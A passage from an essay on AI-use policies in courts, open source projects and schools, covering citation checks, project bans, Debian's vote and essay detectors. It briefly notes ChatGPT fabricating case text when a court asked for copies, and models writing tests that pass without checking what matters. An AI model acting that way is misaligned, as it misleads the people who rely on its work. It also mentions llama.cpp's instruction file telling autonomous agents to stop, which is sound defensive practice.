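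The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a new rule, because models, awareness and court policies all changed during 2026. Florida's rule took effect near the end of the second quarter, after the worldwide decline had begun, and the Tenth Circuit's rule hasn't taken effect yet. When Florida changed its rule, the database listed only 54 cases from the state over several years, too few for a convincing comparison by quarter. A better test would run the same citation check on random samples of filings from before and after June 2026, both in Florida and in a similar state without a new rule.

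### Checking citations by machine

Such a check is now fairly cheap. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, into which they had inserted five kinds of error. They then let OpenAI's GPT-5 search legal databases and the web before judging each citation. The results depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Share GPT-5 caught |
| --- | --- |
| The cited case does not exist | 100% |
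| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| A real case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall it caught 82.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on page numbers to free databases, which often leave out the official pagination. Catching the first two kinds of error doesn't really require a language model, since a program can look up the citation and compare the name.

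A court would also need to know how often the software flags correct citations. Suppose it receives 10,000 briefs a year with 30 citations each, and a person needs two minutes to look one up. Checking all 300,000 by hand would take 10,000 hours. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, a clerk could clear the false alarms in about 100 hours, plus the time for the real errors. The clerk should check the flagged citations before anyone accuses the filer, as ICLR's chairs did with flagged references.

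Courts could also make enforcement easier by having filers supply the evidence. In National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would match the citations to the copies and reject a filing if a copy was missing. Walter admits that this adds work and makes the record larger, but argues that lawyers must check their cases anyway and can save each one as they read it.

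When the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. This suggests Walter is wrong to say that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text. The system would have to compare each copy with an official source, which would make the copy hardly necessary.

Compulsory hyperlinks would avoid that problem. If every citation had to link to the decision in a database the court trusts, software could test whether the link opens a case with the right name, and a judge could read the passage with one click. But the links would work only for decisions in that database, so a court would need free access to nearly all case law or an exception for decisions the database lacks. A link also proves only that the case exists, so someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

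Both methods can detect a fake case when a document is filed, before anyone else spends much time on it. The court could then return the document for correction and sanction only people who file the same citation again. This would especially help a tenant using a chatbot, who could fix the mistake before the landlord's lawyer bills for finding it.

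## Open source: who pays for judging each contribution

A court can order a lawyer who files fake citations to pay for the time wasted on them, but open source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have no such power. Their projects publish code that anyone may use and change, and many rely on strangers for improvements. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting such projects, a stranger offers a change by opening a pull request, which the maintainers review and merge or reject.

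Writing a change used to take long enough to put off people whose changes had little chance. Suppose a contributor values an accepted change at ten hours of work, perhaps because it looks good on a CV. If the change takes four hours to write, it is worth trying only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If a model writes it in 12 minutes, a chance of 2% is enough. More generally, someone who gains *b* from acceptance and spends *c* on writing will submit whenever

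chance of acceptance > *c* / *b*.

This formula leaves out the maintainers' time. Under a case-by-case standard, if each review takes an hour and each submitted change has a 2% chance of being merged, maintainers spend an average of 50 hours reviewing for every change they merge. A ban that people obey shifts the burden to contributors, who have to write code by hand again, including those whose AI-assisted code would have been good.

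*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, who wrote that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". FastAPI's guidelines call low-effort AI submissions a "Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". Established contributors can cause the problem too. A member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, submitted 19,000 lines that he had generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers then signed a petition for a ban.

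The evidence that AI code takes more effort to review is mostly indirect. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests as such, but they wanted a limited change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer for it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by the same team, 158 of 225 respondents found AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human ones. About 53% said they would trust a human author's reasoning on difficult code, while 15% would trust AI output because it passed the tests. These findings are self-reported, and review times weren't measured. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

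However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged requests from coding agents (programs that write and submit code largely on their own) faster than requests from humans in every month it covered. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written requests had no recorded review, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Maintainers probably ran some of those agents themselves. The imbalance seems to come more from unsolicited code sent by strangers than from AI code in general.

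### What the policies say

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for rules on contributors' use of AI. They found 245 policies, added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed 90% of the time.

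About 83% of the policies permitted or encouraged AI in code and 15% forbade it, but only 15 policies forbade it for every kind of contribution. Permission usually came with conditions. About 67% of policies required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the code, and 49% required disclosure. Projects were stricter about comments and discussions than about code, with 28% of policies forbidding AI there, twice the share that permitted it. This makes sense if maintainers use these conversations to check whether contributors understand their changes.

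The percentages cover only projects with a written AI policy. The search found no such policy in about seven in eight of the popular repositories, so their maintainers judge AI code by their existing general standards.

Maintainers who do write AI policies often revise them. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 AI policy files, 84 of which dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Most of the revisions with a clear explanation tightened quality controls, clarified disclosure or stressed human accountability, but one project removed its ban on AI-generated requests. Many of these rules lasted less than a year, and a detailed rule is worth writing only if maintainers can use it to decide enough cases before it goes out of date.

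Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind such policies in 67 projects as of February 2026. They found many of the projects by following references from one policy to another, so the counts don't show how common each view is. Maintainers of 14 projects considered some AI material too risky to review at all. Another 40 projects allowed it under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. The remaining 13 applied their ordinary quality requirements and added little specific to AI. Oh My Zsh, a popular command-line add-on, is in this last group. Its maintainers write, "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability."

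The groups overlap, since about 43% of the projects with special conditions also excluded some contributions outright, such as fully AI-generated requests or unverified security reports.

### Bans against legal risk

QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, declines contributions that its maintainers believe "include or derive from AI generated content". They call the copyright and licence status of such material "ill-defined". A project can license only code that its contributors had the right to contribute, and a model may reproduce someone else's code without the contributor noticing. NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" and bars anyone from adding it without prior written approval from the group that runs the project. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned AI-assisted contributions since 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

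The policy of GCC, a widely used compiler, depends on whether a contribution is "legally significant". Very short pieces of code may have no copyright protection, so they carry little of the copyright risk. The game engine Godot similarly distinguishes "substantial" code from trivial changes. Its policy, quoted by Hora and colleagues, treats a change of fewer than 15 lines as trivial "unless otherwise shown".

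The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code under the same unsettled law. Its maintainers let only a human certify that a change can legally be included, so the risk falls on the person who signs. They also ask contributors to say when AI helped, but recently stopped requiring them to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

None of these legal arguments depends on how good the code is. An excellent patch from a model therefore doesn't answer QEMU's objection, but a court ruling that settled who owns model output might. The ban doesn't cover people who copy code they have no right to, though existing rules already forbid that. QEMU's maintainers can reasonably argue that people who copy code usually know they are doing it, while people who accept a model's suggestion usually can't tell whether it was copied.

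### Bans that save review time

The maintainers of Immich, a program for storing photos, have a different reason for their policy. They ask people not to open pull requests generated with a language model because such code needs a lot of back-and-forth, which they call "a very inefficient use of our time" (quoted in Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). The maintainers of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, share this concern but have no general ban. They allow contributors to use AI if a human reads and understands the result, and ask that a contribution be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review.

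What a ban should cover depends on which of these purposes it has. A ban meant to reduce legal risk can exempt a three-line fix but should bind the project's founder as strictly as a stranger. A ban meant to save time could exempt the founder, whose work colleagues know how to review, but should probably cover the three-line fix, because a hundred trivial fixes take a long time to sort. The purpose also affects how much a hidden violation matters. If a stranger conceals AI use and the code is good, maintainers who only wanted to save time have lost nothing. A project worried about copyright, however, now contains the code it tried to keep out, though it can at least show that it prohibited such code.

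Saving time doesn't require a ban, either. In the formula at the start of this section, a project can discourage hopeless requests by raising *c* or lowering *b*. Yang and colleagues describe several ways of doing this:

- Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own machines.
- PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires each request to address an issue that the maintainers consider ready for work.
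- llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires security reports to include a working demonstration of the flaw.
- curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports because the money encouraged people to invent flaws.

The first three measures make the contributor do some of the checking, and the last reduces what a bad report can earn. Maintainers can apply most of them without finding out who wrote the code. They also have drawbacks. A researcher who has found a real vulnerability but only half understands it may not be able to produce a working demonstration, and some people who searched for flaws in curl for the money will have stopped. Test results are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can write tests that pass without checking the part that matters. One respondent in *Plausible Is Not Enough* trusted only the code itself, not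 any model-generated evidence.

Other projects instead restrict contributions based on who submits them. The maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, close new contributors' requests if they are mostly AI-generated, and PocketBase has temporarily stopped taking requests from anyone outside its existing group. An account's history is easy to check, unlike the origin of its code, but it is only a rough guide to how careful a contributor is, and these rules can turn away newcomers who would have become experienced contributors.

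### Zig's bet on contributors

The Zig programming language has one of the strictest bans, forbidding language models in pull requests, bug reports and comments, even for translation. People who don't write English well may post in their own language, and readers can translate for themselves. This makes the ban less unfair to them than a journal's ban on AI editing.

Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation defends the ban with an argument he calls "contributor poker", which Willison (2026) summarises. A successful project receives more requests than its maintainers can handle. Zig's team still helps newcomers fix imperfect work, rather than accepting only polished requests, because a few of those newcomers will become trusted, productive colleagues. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". If a model wrote the change, the team's comments don't help anyone grow,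 even if the change is perfect.

Whether helping a newcomer is worthwhile depends heavily on the odds that they stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that helping with a first request takes three hours, and that one newcomer in 20 becomes a regular contributor who saves the team 200 hours. The average return is 10 hours, so the help is worthwhile even if the request itself is worthless. If only one in 200 people who submit AI-written code stays, the average return is one hour, and the team loses two hours on each request unless the code is worth that much.

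Nobody seems to have measured these odds for Zig. Most newcomers to any project don't stay long. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the changes. Cro's bet can still succeed if the few who stay contribute a lot. The argument also assumes that people who use AI learn less from review. That is likely for someone who pastes the reviewer's comments into a chatbot, but less likely for someone who used a model to navigate unfamiliar code.

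Zig's ban on AI-assisted contributions can keep out valuable code from experienced programmers, and Bun looks like an example. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, written in Zig, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its developers use AI heavily and keep a fork (a modified copy) of the Zig compiler. They recently made the fork compile Bun four times as fast, and said they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig because of the ban.

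The ban may have hurt Zig less than that suggests. Willison adds in an update that one of Zig's core contributors said they wouldn't have accepted this patch anyway, because the technique affects the design of the language itself. The ban may still keep out other patches that Zig's maintainers would have wanted but will rarely hear about.

Willison asks why a maintainer would discuss a pull request with a stranger if a model did most of the work, since the maintainer could ask a model for the same change directly. Such requests would become less valuable as models improve, even if the code in them gets better. A stranger's report of a bug that the maintainers hadn't noticed would keep its value.

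A narrower rule can protect newcomers' learning by making them solve beginner issues without AI. Two of the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues collected forbid AI only on issues that are marked as easy and come with instructions. LLVM likewise forbids it on the issues it sets aside for beginners. A project with such a rule can still accept a large AI-assisted improvement from someone like Bun's developers.

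### Codeberg votes for a ban

Zig's maintainers moved their project from GitHub to Codeberg, a host run by a non-profit association. They expected fewer violations there because GitHub kept promoting its AI features. In July 2026 the association's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit "vibe-coded projects" in Codeberg's terms of use. About half of the active members took part. Vibe coding usually means letting a model write software while paying little attention to the code.

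*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) explains the decision mainly by the burdens that AI places on others. Companies that collect training data overload Codeberg's servers. A type of storage drive that once cost €700 now costs €3,700. Some projects with a single developer and almost no users run as many automated tests and store as many large files as the biggest community projects, and donations pay for this testing and storage.

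The ban is a poor way to save storage and computing time. It is over-inclusive because it excludes a 200-line vibe-coded script that has no automated tests and uses almost nothing. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a handwritten program whose tests run on 12 kinds of computer every night. A limit on each project's usage would address both cases, and Codeberg could enforce it by measuring that usage. The ban also will not stop companies from crawling the site.

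The ban makes more sense as a statement about what the association is for. Its members also voted that AI of this kind is incompatible with responsible open source work, and Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues worry that people who generate single-use software from scratch stop sharing and improving common tools. An association can decline to host things its members object to, even when hosting them would be little burden. Someone with a harmless script can put it on another site, which is easier than finding another court or university.

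### Debian votes against one

A month later the developers of Debian, one of the oldest versions of Linux, voted on eight proposals and "None of the above". Voters ranked the options, and the winner had to beat each of the others in a direct comparison. The table combines Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) with *Debian General Resolution* (2026), a comparison of the proposals that somebody made with AI and published with a warning about possible errors.

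| Proposal | Contributions made with AI | Disclosure | Winner's votes against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Use of Generative AI (winner) | Neither endorsed nor prohibited | Encouraged | |
| Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Permitted | Required | 203 to 148 |
| A cautious approach to generative AI | Discouraged where practical | Encouraged | 210 to 130 |
| Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Accepted | Required | 232 to 115 |
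| Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Discouraged | Encouraged | 244 to 154 |
| Debian is created by humans | Output forbidden, assistance allowed | Not applicable | 251 to 139 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical, update Code of Conduct | Discouraged | Required | 272 to 127 |
| Ban LLM contributions from Debian via Social Contract | Forbidden | Not applicable | 287 to 115 |

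The full ban would have changed Debian's Social Contract, one of its founding documents, so it needed three votes in favour for every vote against. It would have failed even with a simple majority requirement, because only 144 voters preferred it to "None of the above", while 257 voters preferred the reverse. The narrower ban on AI output needed only a simple majority and got one, 213 to 192, but lost heavily to the winning option. Compulsory disclosure came closest to winning.

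Some people who dislike AI evidently had doubts about banning it. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) wrote that he would make language models disappear if he had a magic wand. But he also worried about dividing the project, and about discouraging new contributors with a policy that Debian might later struggle to defend.

Under the winning proposal, contributors are responsible for the quality, correctness and licensing of what they submit, whatever tool they used. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two more specific provisions. Nobody may give an outside AI service confidential material, such as unpublished security flaws, without explicit authorisation. Anyone planning bulk changes should discuss them first and name a human who is responsible for them. Debian has thus combined a general duty with a fixed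 prohibition, and its developers will mostly keep judging each contribution as before.

Pogorelec points out that the resolution relies on human review but adds nothing to it, even though people tend to skip review when AI increases the volume of code. This may be less of a problem for Debian than for most projects, because a newcomer's package normally needs a sponsor, an established developer who decides that the newcomer is worth the effort before the code goes in. A project that lets anyone with a GitHub account submit pull requests has no such filter.

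### Enforcing what nobody can verify

A maintainer usually can't prove that a model wrote a patch, so some projects' policies let maintainers reject code without proof. QEMU declines code that its maintainers believe to be AI-generated. Deno, another JavaScript system, permits AI but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. "No AI-generated code" is fairly close to a rule for contributors, who know what they did, but the maintainer applying it has to make a judgment.

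For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar word in the title or label. After removing false matches, they found 1,786 requests from 76 repositories. Maintainers merged 11 of them. Half of the requests closed without merging were closed within about six hours, and the typical request received one comment.

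The maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, about a quarter. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, which included violations of outright bans and of conditions such as disclosure. In another 117, they said only that the request looked AI-generated. Other requests had faults that anyone could check, such as code that failed to build (42 cases), missing evidence of testing (67) or duplication of an open request (76).

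A ban lets maintainers close a pull request by linking to the policy instead of debating the patch. Without a ban, a polite maintainer who doubts a 900-line patch has to read enough of it to say what is wrong, and the contributor can have a model write a reply to every point. If reading and arguing takes 40 minutes and linking takes two, 100 such requests take about 3 hours with a ban instead of 67. This saves time even if maintainers can't detect AI reliably, as long as contributors accept the maintainer's judgment as final.

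This is easier to defend in open source than in a university, where a wrongly accused student can lose a degree. Nobody has a right to get a patch merged, and a contributor who disagrees with the maintainers can usually keep the change in a fork. Still, someone who spent two weekends on a patch may be hurt when a volunteer calls it slop after six minutes, and may not come back. Only 4% of the contributors in the study protested, which could mean that the maintainers were usually right or that wrongly accused people left without objecting.

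Some projects give contributors an easy way to object. Electron, a system for building desktop applications, has a bot that invites people to resubmit if it closed their request by mistake. Refined GitHub's bot asks suspected authors for a screenshot or video if they are human and tested the change. This is a rebuttable presumption that an honest contributor can overcome in a few minutes.

With a ban, people also know what is welcome before they start. Bun's developers did not submit their faster compiler to Zig, so nobody at Zig had to reject it. Bans deter people who read the policy and care about it, presumably the more considerate contributors. At Click, a Python library whose maintainers allow no generative AI, 256 people opened 291 of the requests in the study, and many of them had probably never seen the policy.

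Maintainers have begun to address coding agents directly. These agents often read an instruction file when they start work on a project, and the maintainers of llama.cpp use their project's file to tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. An agent that obeys would enforce the ban without taking up anyone's time. Yang and colleagues note that this works only if agents read such files and comply with them.

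### Review work after a policy

Nobody knows how many people Click's ban turned away, so the project's 291 requests don't show that the ban failed. Measuring a ban's effect would require counting requests and maintainers' hours before and after it, both in projects that adopted one and in similar projects that didn't. No study cited here does this. Yang and colleagues analyse what policies say without testing whether they work, and Raskin and colleagues count only the requests that maintainers flagged.

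Rahman and colleagues cite some evidence on softer policies. In a study by Chen and others, projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. These projects may differ from others in ways that explain this, but the result is more encouraging than the one for academic journals, where AI text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

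Disclosure also seems more common in software. About 14% of the requests that maintainers flagged as slop had disclosed AI use from the start, while in journals only about one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. The two groups aren't really comparable, and some coding agents add a credit line to the record of a change by default, so an author can disclose AI use without deciding to.

Newcomers also seem to bear part of the burden. Rahman and colleagues describe research on 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. The drop could have occurred because the contributions got worse or because maintainers now trust strangers less. If maintainers are less trusting, careful newcomers lose out even in projects that never adopted a ban.

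An early test of using AI reviewers to reduce the work of applying a standard was disappointing. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed maintainers whose projects adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Afterwards they dealt with about 14% more comments per request and 10% more requests. Some of that may be useful work that they wouldn't have got to before. But requests from bots kept rising after the projects adopted the AI reviewer, so the maintainers had more code to judge, even with its help.

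## Schools: who bears the errors

A false accusation of using AI does more harm to a student than to an open source contributor, because the student can fail a course over it. But schools have an advantage over maintainers and journal editors. They own many of the devices and networks that students use, so they can block a tool instead of looking for traces of it afterwards.

### New York bans AI twice

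New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, for teachers as well as students. The education department cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Los Angeles had blocked it a month earlier. Students in both cities could still open ChatGPT on their own phones.

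New York's chancellor, David Banks, reversed the block in May. In an essay quoted by Education Week (2023), he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. His reasons had little to do with whether the block had worked, so the reversal isn't evidence that it failed.

In March 2026 a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, tried something closer to a standard. His "traffic light" guidance gave a red light to using AI to decide grades or discipline and a green light to using it to plan lessons. Most student use got a yellow light, which told teachers to decide carefully when and how to allow it. Critics called this vague, Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. Parents could not tell from a yellow light whether or how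 their child's class would use AI. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, and Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Many of those parents opposed AI in schools altogether, so more precise rules on permitted use might not have satisfied them.

On 2 September 2026, New York City replaced the guidance with a one-year ban on generative AI for students from preschool to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school students. High schools can apply to join five pilot programmes. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) caps the pilots at 50,000 students and five classes per school. Teachers must supervise all AI use in the pilots. Companion chatbots, which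 are built to act as friends, are banned in every grade.

The ban has exceptions for assistive technology, translation for students learning English, and supervised career courses in high school. The team that writes a disabled student's individual support plan decides what the student needs. New York thus has a fixed rule for most children and a case-by-case standard for those the rule would hurt most, applied by people who already know them.

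Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use safely. He said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that would profit. The city will revisit the policy after a panel of students, parents, teachers and others reports in April 2027.

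Los Angeles went further, barring all of its roughly 378,000 students from generative AI on district devices. Until then, according to K-12 Dive, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course and reviewing the district's responsible-use policy. Senior administrators made the change themselves, and members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) quotes one board member who had thought last year's policy still applied, which shows that even a clear ban gives no notice to people who haven't heard of it.

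### What a school can switch off

Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, asked experts whether such bans are technically possible. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, doubted that a district can simply switch off generative AI. Slide software uses it to suggest layouts, and translation apps and some text prediction tools use it too. Google shows an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summary, but a student who runs a search will probably read it before remembering the instruction.

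Lee thinks the districts mostly mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem for a student. He expects odd cases in which someone asks about a product the policy's authors hadn't considered. New York tries to settle many of these cases centrally. It is disabling the AI features of more than 38 products or dropping the products, including any whose AI cannot be turned off. A teacher then doesn't have to decide whether a reading app counts as AI.

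Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, told Klein it is lazy to argue that because AI is in everything, schools shouldn't try to ban it. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Two months later, Google was planning an on/off switch for AI in schools, according to *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026). That fits Clancy's prediction, though Google may have had other reasons.

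A filter makes mistakes, but they are usually cheap. If it blocks a harmless website, a pupil loses ten minutes and asks the teacher for another source. Nobody has to decide whether she cheated. (ICML's hidden text also worked because the conference controlled the file that people fed to the model.)

The ban leaves open what happens to a student who gets around the filters. When a reporter asked whether students who used AI would be punished, Mamdani named no penalty and said that implementation would begin with principals, superintendents and teachers (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)). In Schlag's terms, the ban has a firm trigger and a very loose response. If a twelve-year-old uses a chatbot on her phone at lunch, one school could speak to her privately while another calls her parents.

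### How many flagged students are innocent

A ban on AI is harder to enforce for essays written at home, because the school has to judge from the finished essay. Many schools have tried software that estimates whether a model wrote it.

Suppose a school bans AI, 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and 20% of them used AI. A detector catches 80% of the users and wrongly flags 2% of the students who obeyed the ban. It flags 160 of the 200 users and 16 of the 800 innocent students, so one flag in eleven is wrong.

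If only 5% of the students used AI, the same detector would flag 40 of the 50 users and 19 of the 950 innocent students, so almost a third of the flags would be wrong.

| Essays that used AI | Users flagged | Innocent students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 160 | 16 | 9% |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 71% |

If *p* is the share of students who used AI, *d* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false accusation rate, then the share of flags that are wrong is

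*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*).

When a school uses a detector to enforce a ban on AI, a flag becomes weaker evidence that a student used AI as more students obey the ban. A teacher who persuades most of a class to stop using AI should therefore trust the flags less than before, but she may well trust them more, because she now thinks of the remaining users as defiant.

A school could demand a better detector, one whose flags are wrong only one time in a hundred. If 20% of students use AI, that detector could flag no more than about 0.2% of innocent students. If 5% use it, the limit drops to about 0.04%, or one innocent student in 2,400.

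At a 2% false-flag rate, an honest student who hands in ten essays a year would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. But errors probably depend on how a person writes, in which case most honest students will never have a problem and a few will have to defend themselves repeatedly.

### Measured error rates

The best commercial detectors now have false-positive rates well below 2% on some kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them and an open-source one on passages such as news articles, product reviews and CVs. Only Pangram Labs' detector could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. At 0.5%, a detector would falsely flag four of the 800 innocent students in the example instead of 16.

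Those passages were not school essays, though, and a student's essay often mixes her own writing with a model's. She may write a draft, ask a model to fix the grammar and accept some of the changes. Mixed text like this was also the main reason two detectors disagreed so widely about the reviews at ICLR. A school that allows grammar help but bans drafting with AI would need software that can reliably tell corrected text from generated text.

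Second-language writers have had particular reason to distrust detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. They relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, so the 61% figure is not a reliable estimate for current software.

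A detector with a low average error rate can still produce the same kind of unfairness. Suppose 100 of the 800 innocent students write in a second language, and the detector flags 10% of them but slightly under 1% of the other 700. The average is still 2%, yet ten of the 16 false accusations fall on the second-language writers. A school therefore needs error rates for its own groups of students, which vendors' headline figures don't provide.

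Students who break the rule most carefully are the least likely to be caught. Blume mentions AI tools that make a paper look student-written by adding a few errors or some current slang. A student who knows about these tools may go undetected, while one who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged will not.

### Universities turn detectors off

Several universities have decided that the errors cost too much. Vanderbilt University disabled the AI detector of Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the 1% false accusation rate that the company claimed could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. (That is an upper limit, since it assumes that every paper was honest.)

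Australian Catholic University kept the detector longer, until March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, while her transcript showed her results as withheld.

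A student whose case is dismissed may still have used AI without leaving enough evidence to prove it. But a wrongly accused student who has to produce notes and search histories to clear her name is harmed by the error even if she wins. A university that presumes guilt from a flag has in effect adopted a rebuttable presumption, and proving that one didn't use a chatbot is much harder than sending a maintainer a screenshot of working code.

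A detector can still give a teacher a reason to talk to a student about her essay. If the student can explain her argument and say where she found her examples, the teacher has learned something more useful than a percentage. Each conversation takes perhaps 15 minutes, or 44 hours for the 176 flags in the example. Unlike a detector, it also tests whether the student understood the work, which is presumably what the teacher cares about.

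### Whether AI harms learning

Schools assign essays mainly so that students learn by writing them. That gives schools a reason to ban AI, one that journals and courts mostly lack. A judge wants a correct brief and doesn't mind if the lawyer learned nothing from writing it.

Many studies have examined whether AI interferes with this, but most are weak. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found only 52 studies with strong causal evidence among 1,686 papers. They concluded that AI seems to help more when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use consistently improved learning.

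One of the strongest experiments took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand students to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Students with the tutoring version did far better in practice than those without AI, and about as well on the exam.

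A study of an American maths platform suggests that something similar happens outside experiments. Rismanchian and others compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising text problems than graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. A general decline in effort or in maths teaching would presumably have affected both kinds, so this is fairly good evidence that students were skipping practice and learning less.

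But other experiments have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, and randomly gave some of them generative AI and the rest traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterwards and still knew more a week later. Students who mainly used AI for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it for drafting may have differed from the others to begin with.

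Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and others in which 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that started with encouragement and hints. In another study, an AI tutor for middle school maths produced a significant gain on practised material only when students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Nobody yet knows which features matter most, so schools cannot assume that a tool that gives hints will teach more than one that gives answers.

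Mamdani's claim that evidence is lacking for younger children is fairly well supported. Most of the new studies in the review involved university students, and only five of the 28 studies on students' use took place in American schools. The middle school maths result is a partial exception, but that study found no significant overall improvement on a later test. However, the lack of evidence of benefit doesn't show that AI harms younger children, and most of the evidence of harm also comes from older students.

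Both cities still let teachers use AI, although New York forbids it for grading and for decisions about students. There is some evidence against teachers' use too. In a Turkish experiment in the review, secondary teachers who received an AI tool mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they edited very little. Their students became less motivated, and test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Other studies found that AI helped university teaching assistants give more feedback, so a ban on all teachers' use would be hard to defend. But a district that bans student use because of its effects on learning should probably also monitor how teachers use AI to prepare lessons.

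### The same evidence for a nine-year-old and a student

If the effect depends on how students use AI, then in principle a standard fits the evidence better than a ban. A university could tell students to use AI to explain the material, which helps them, but not to do their work for them, since ghostwriting seems to harm them.

Teachers have to apply a case-by-case standard. A teacher with 150 students who spends five minutes reading each one's chatbot conversation needs 12.5 hours for a single assignment, before reading any essays. The conversation may still not show whether the student used AI to learn or to get the answer. A student who asks for an explanation of a maths problem and gets the full solution has done both. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who works on AI education, told Axios that schools already under stress want to ban ChatGPT (*Confusing school AI policies leave families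 guessing*, 2025). These schools may choose a ban because they lack the time to judge each case, regardless of the research.

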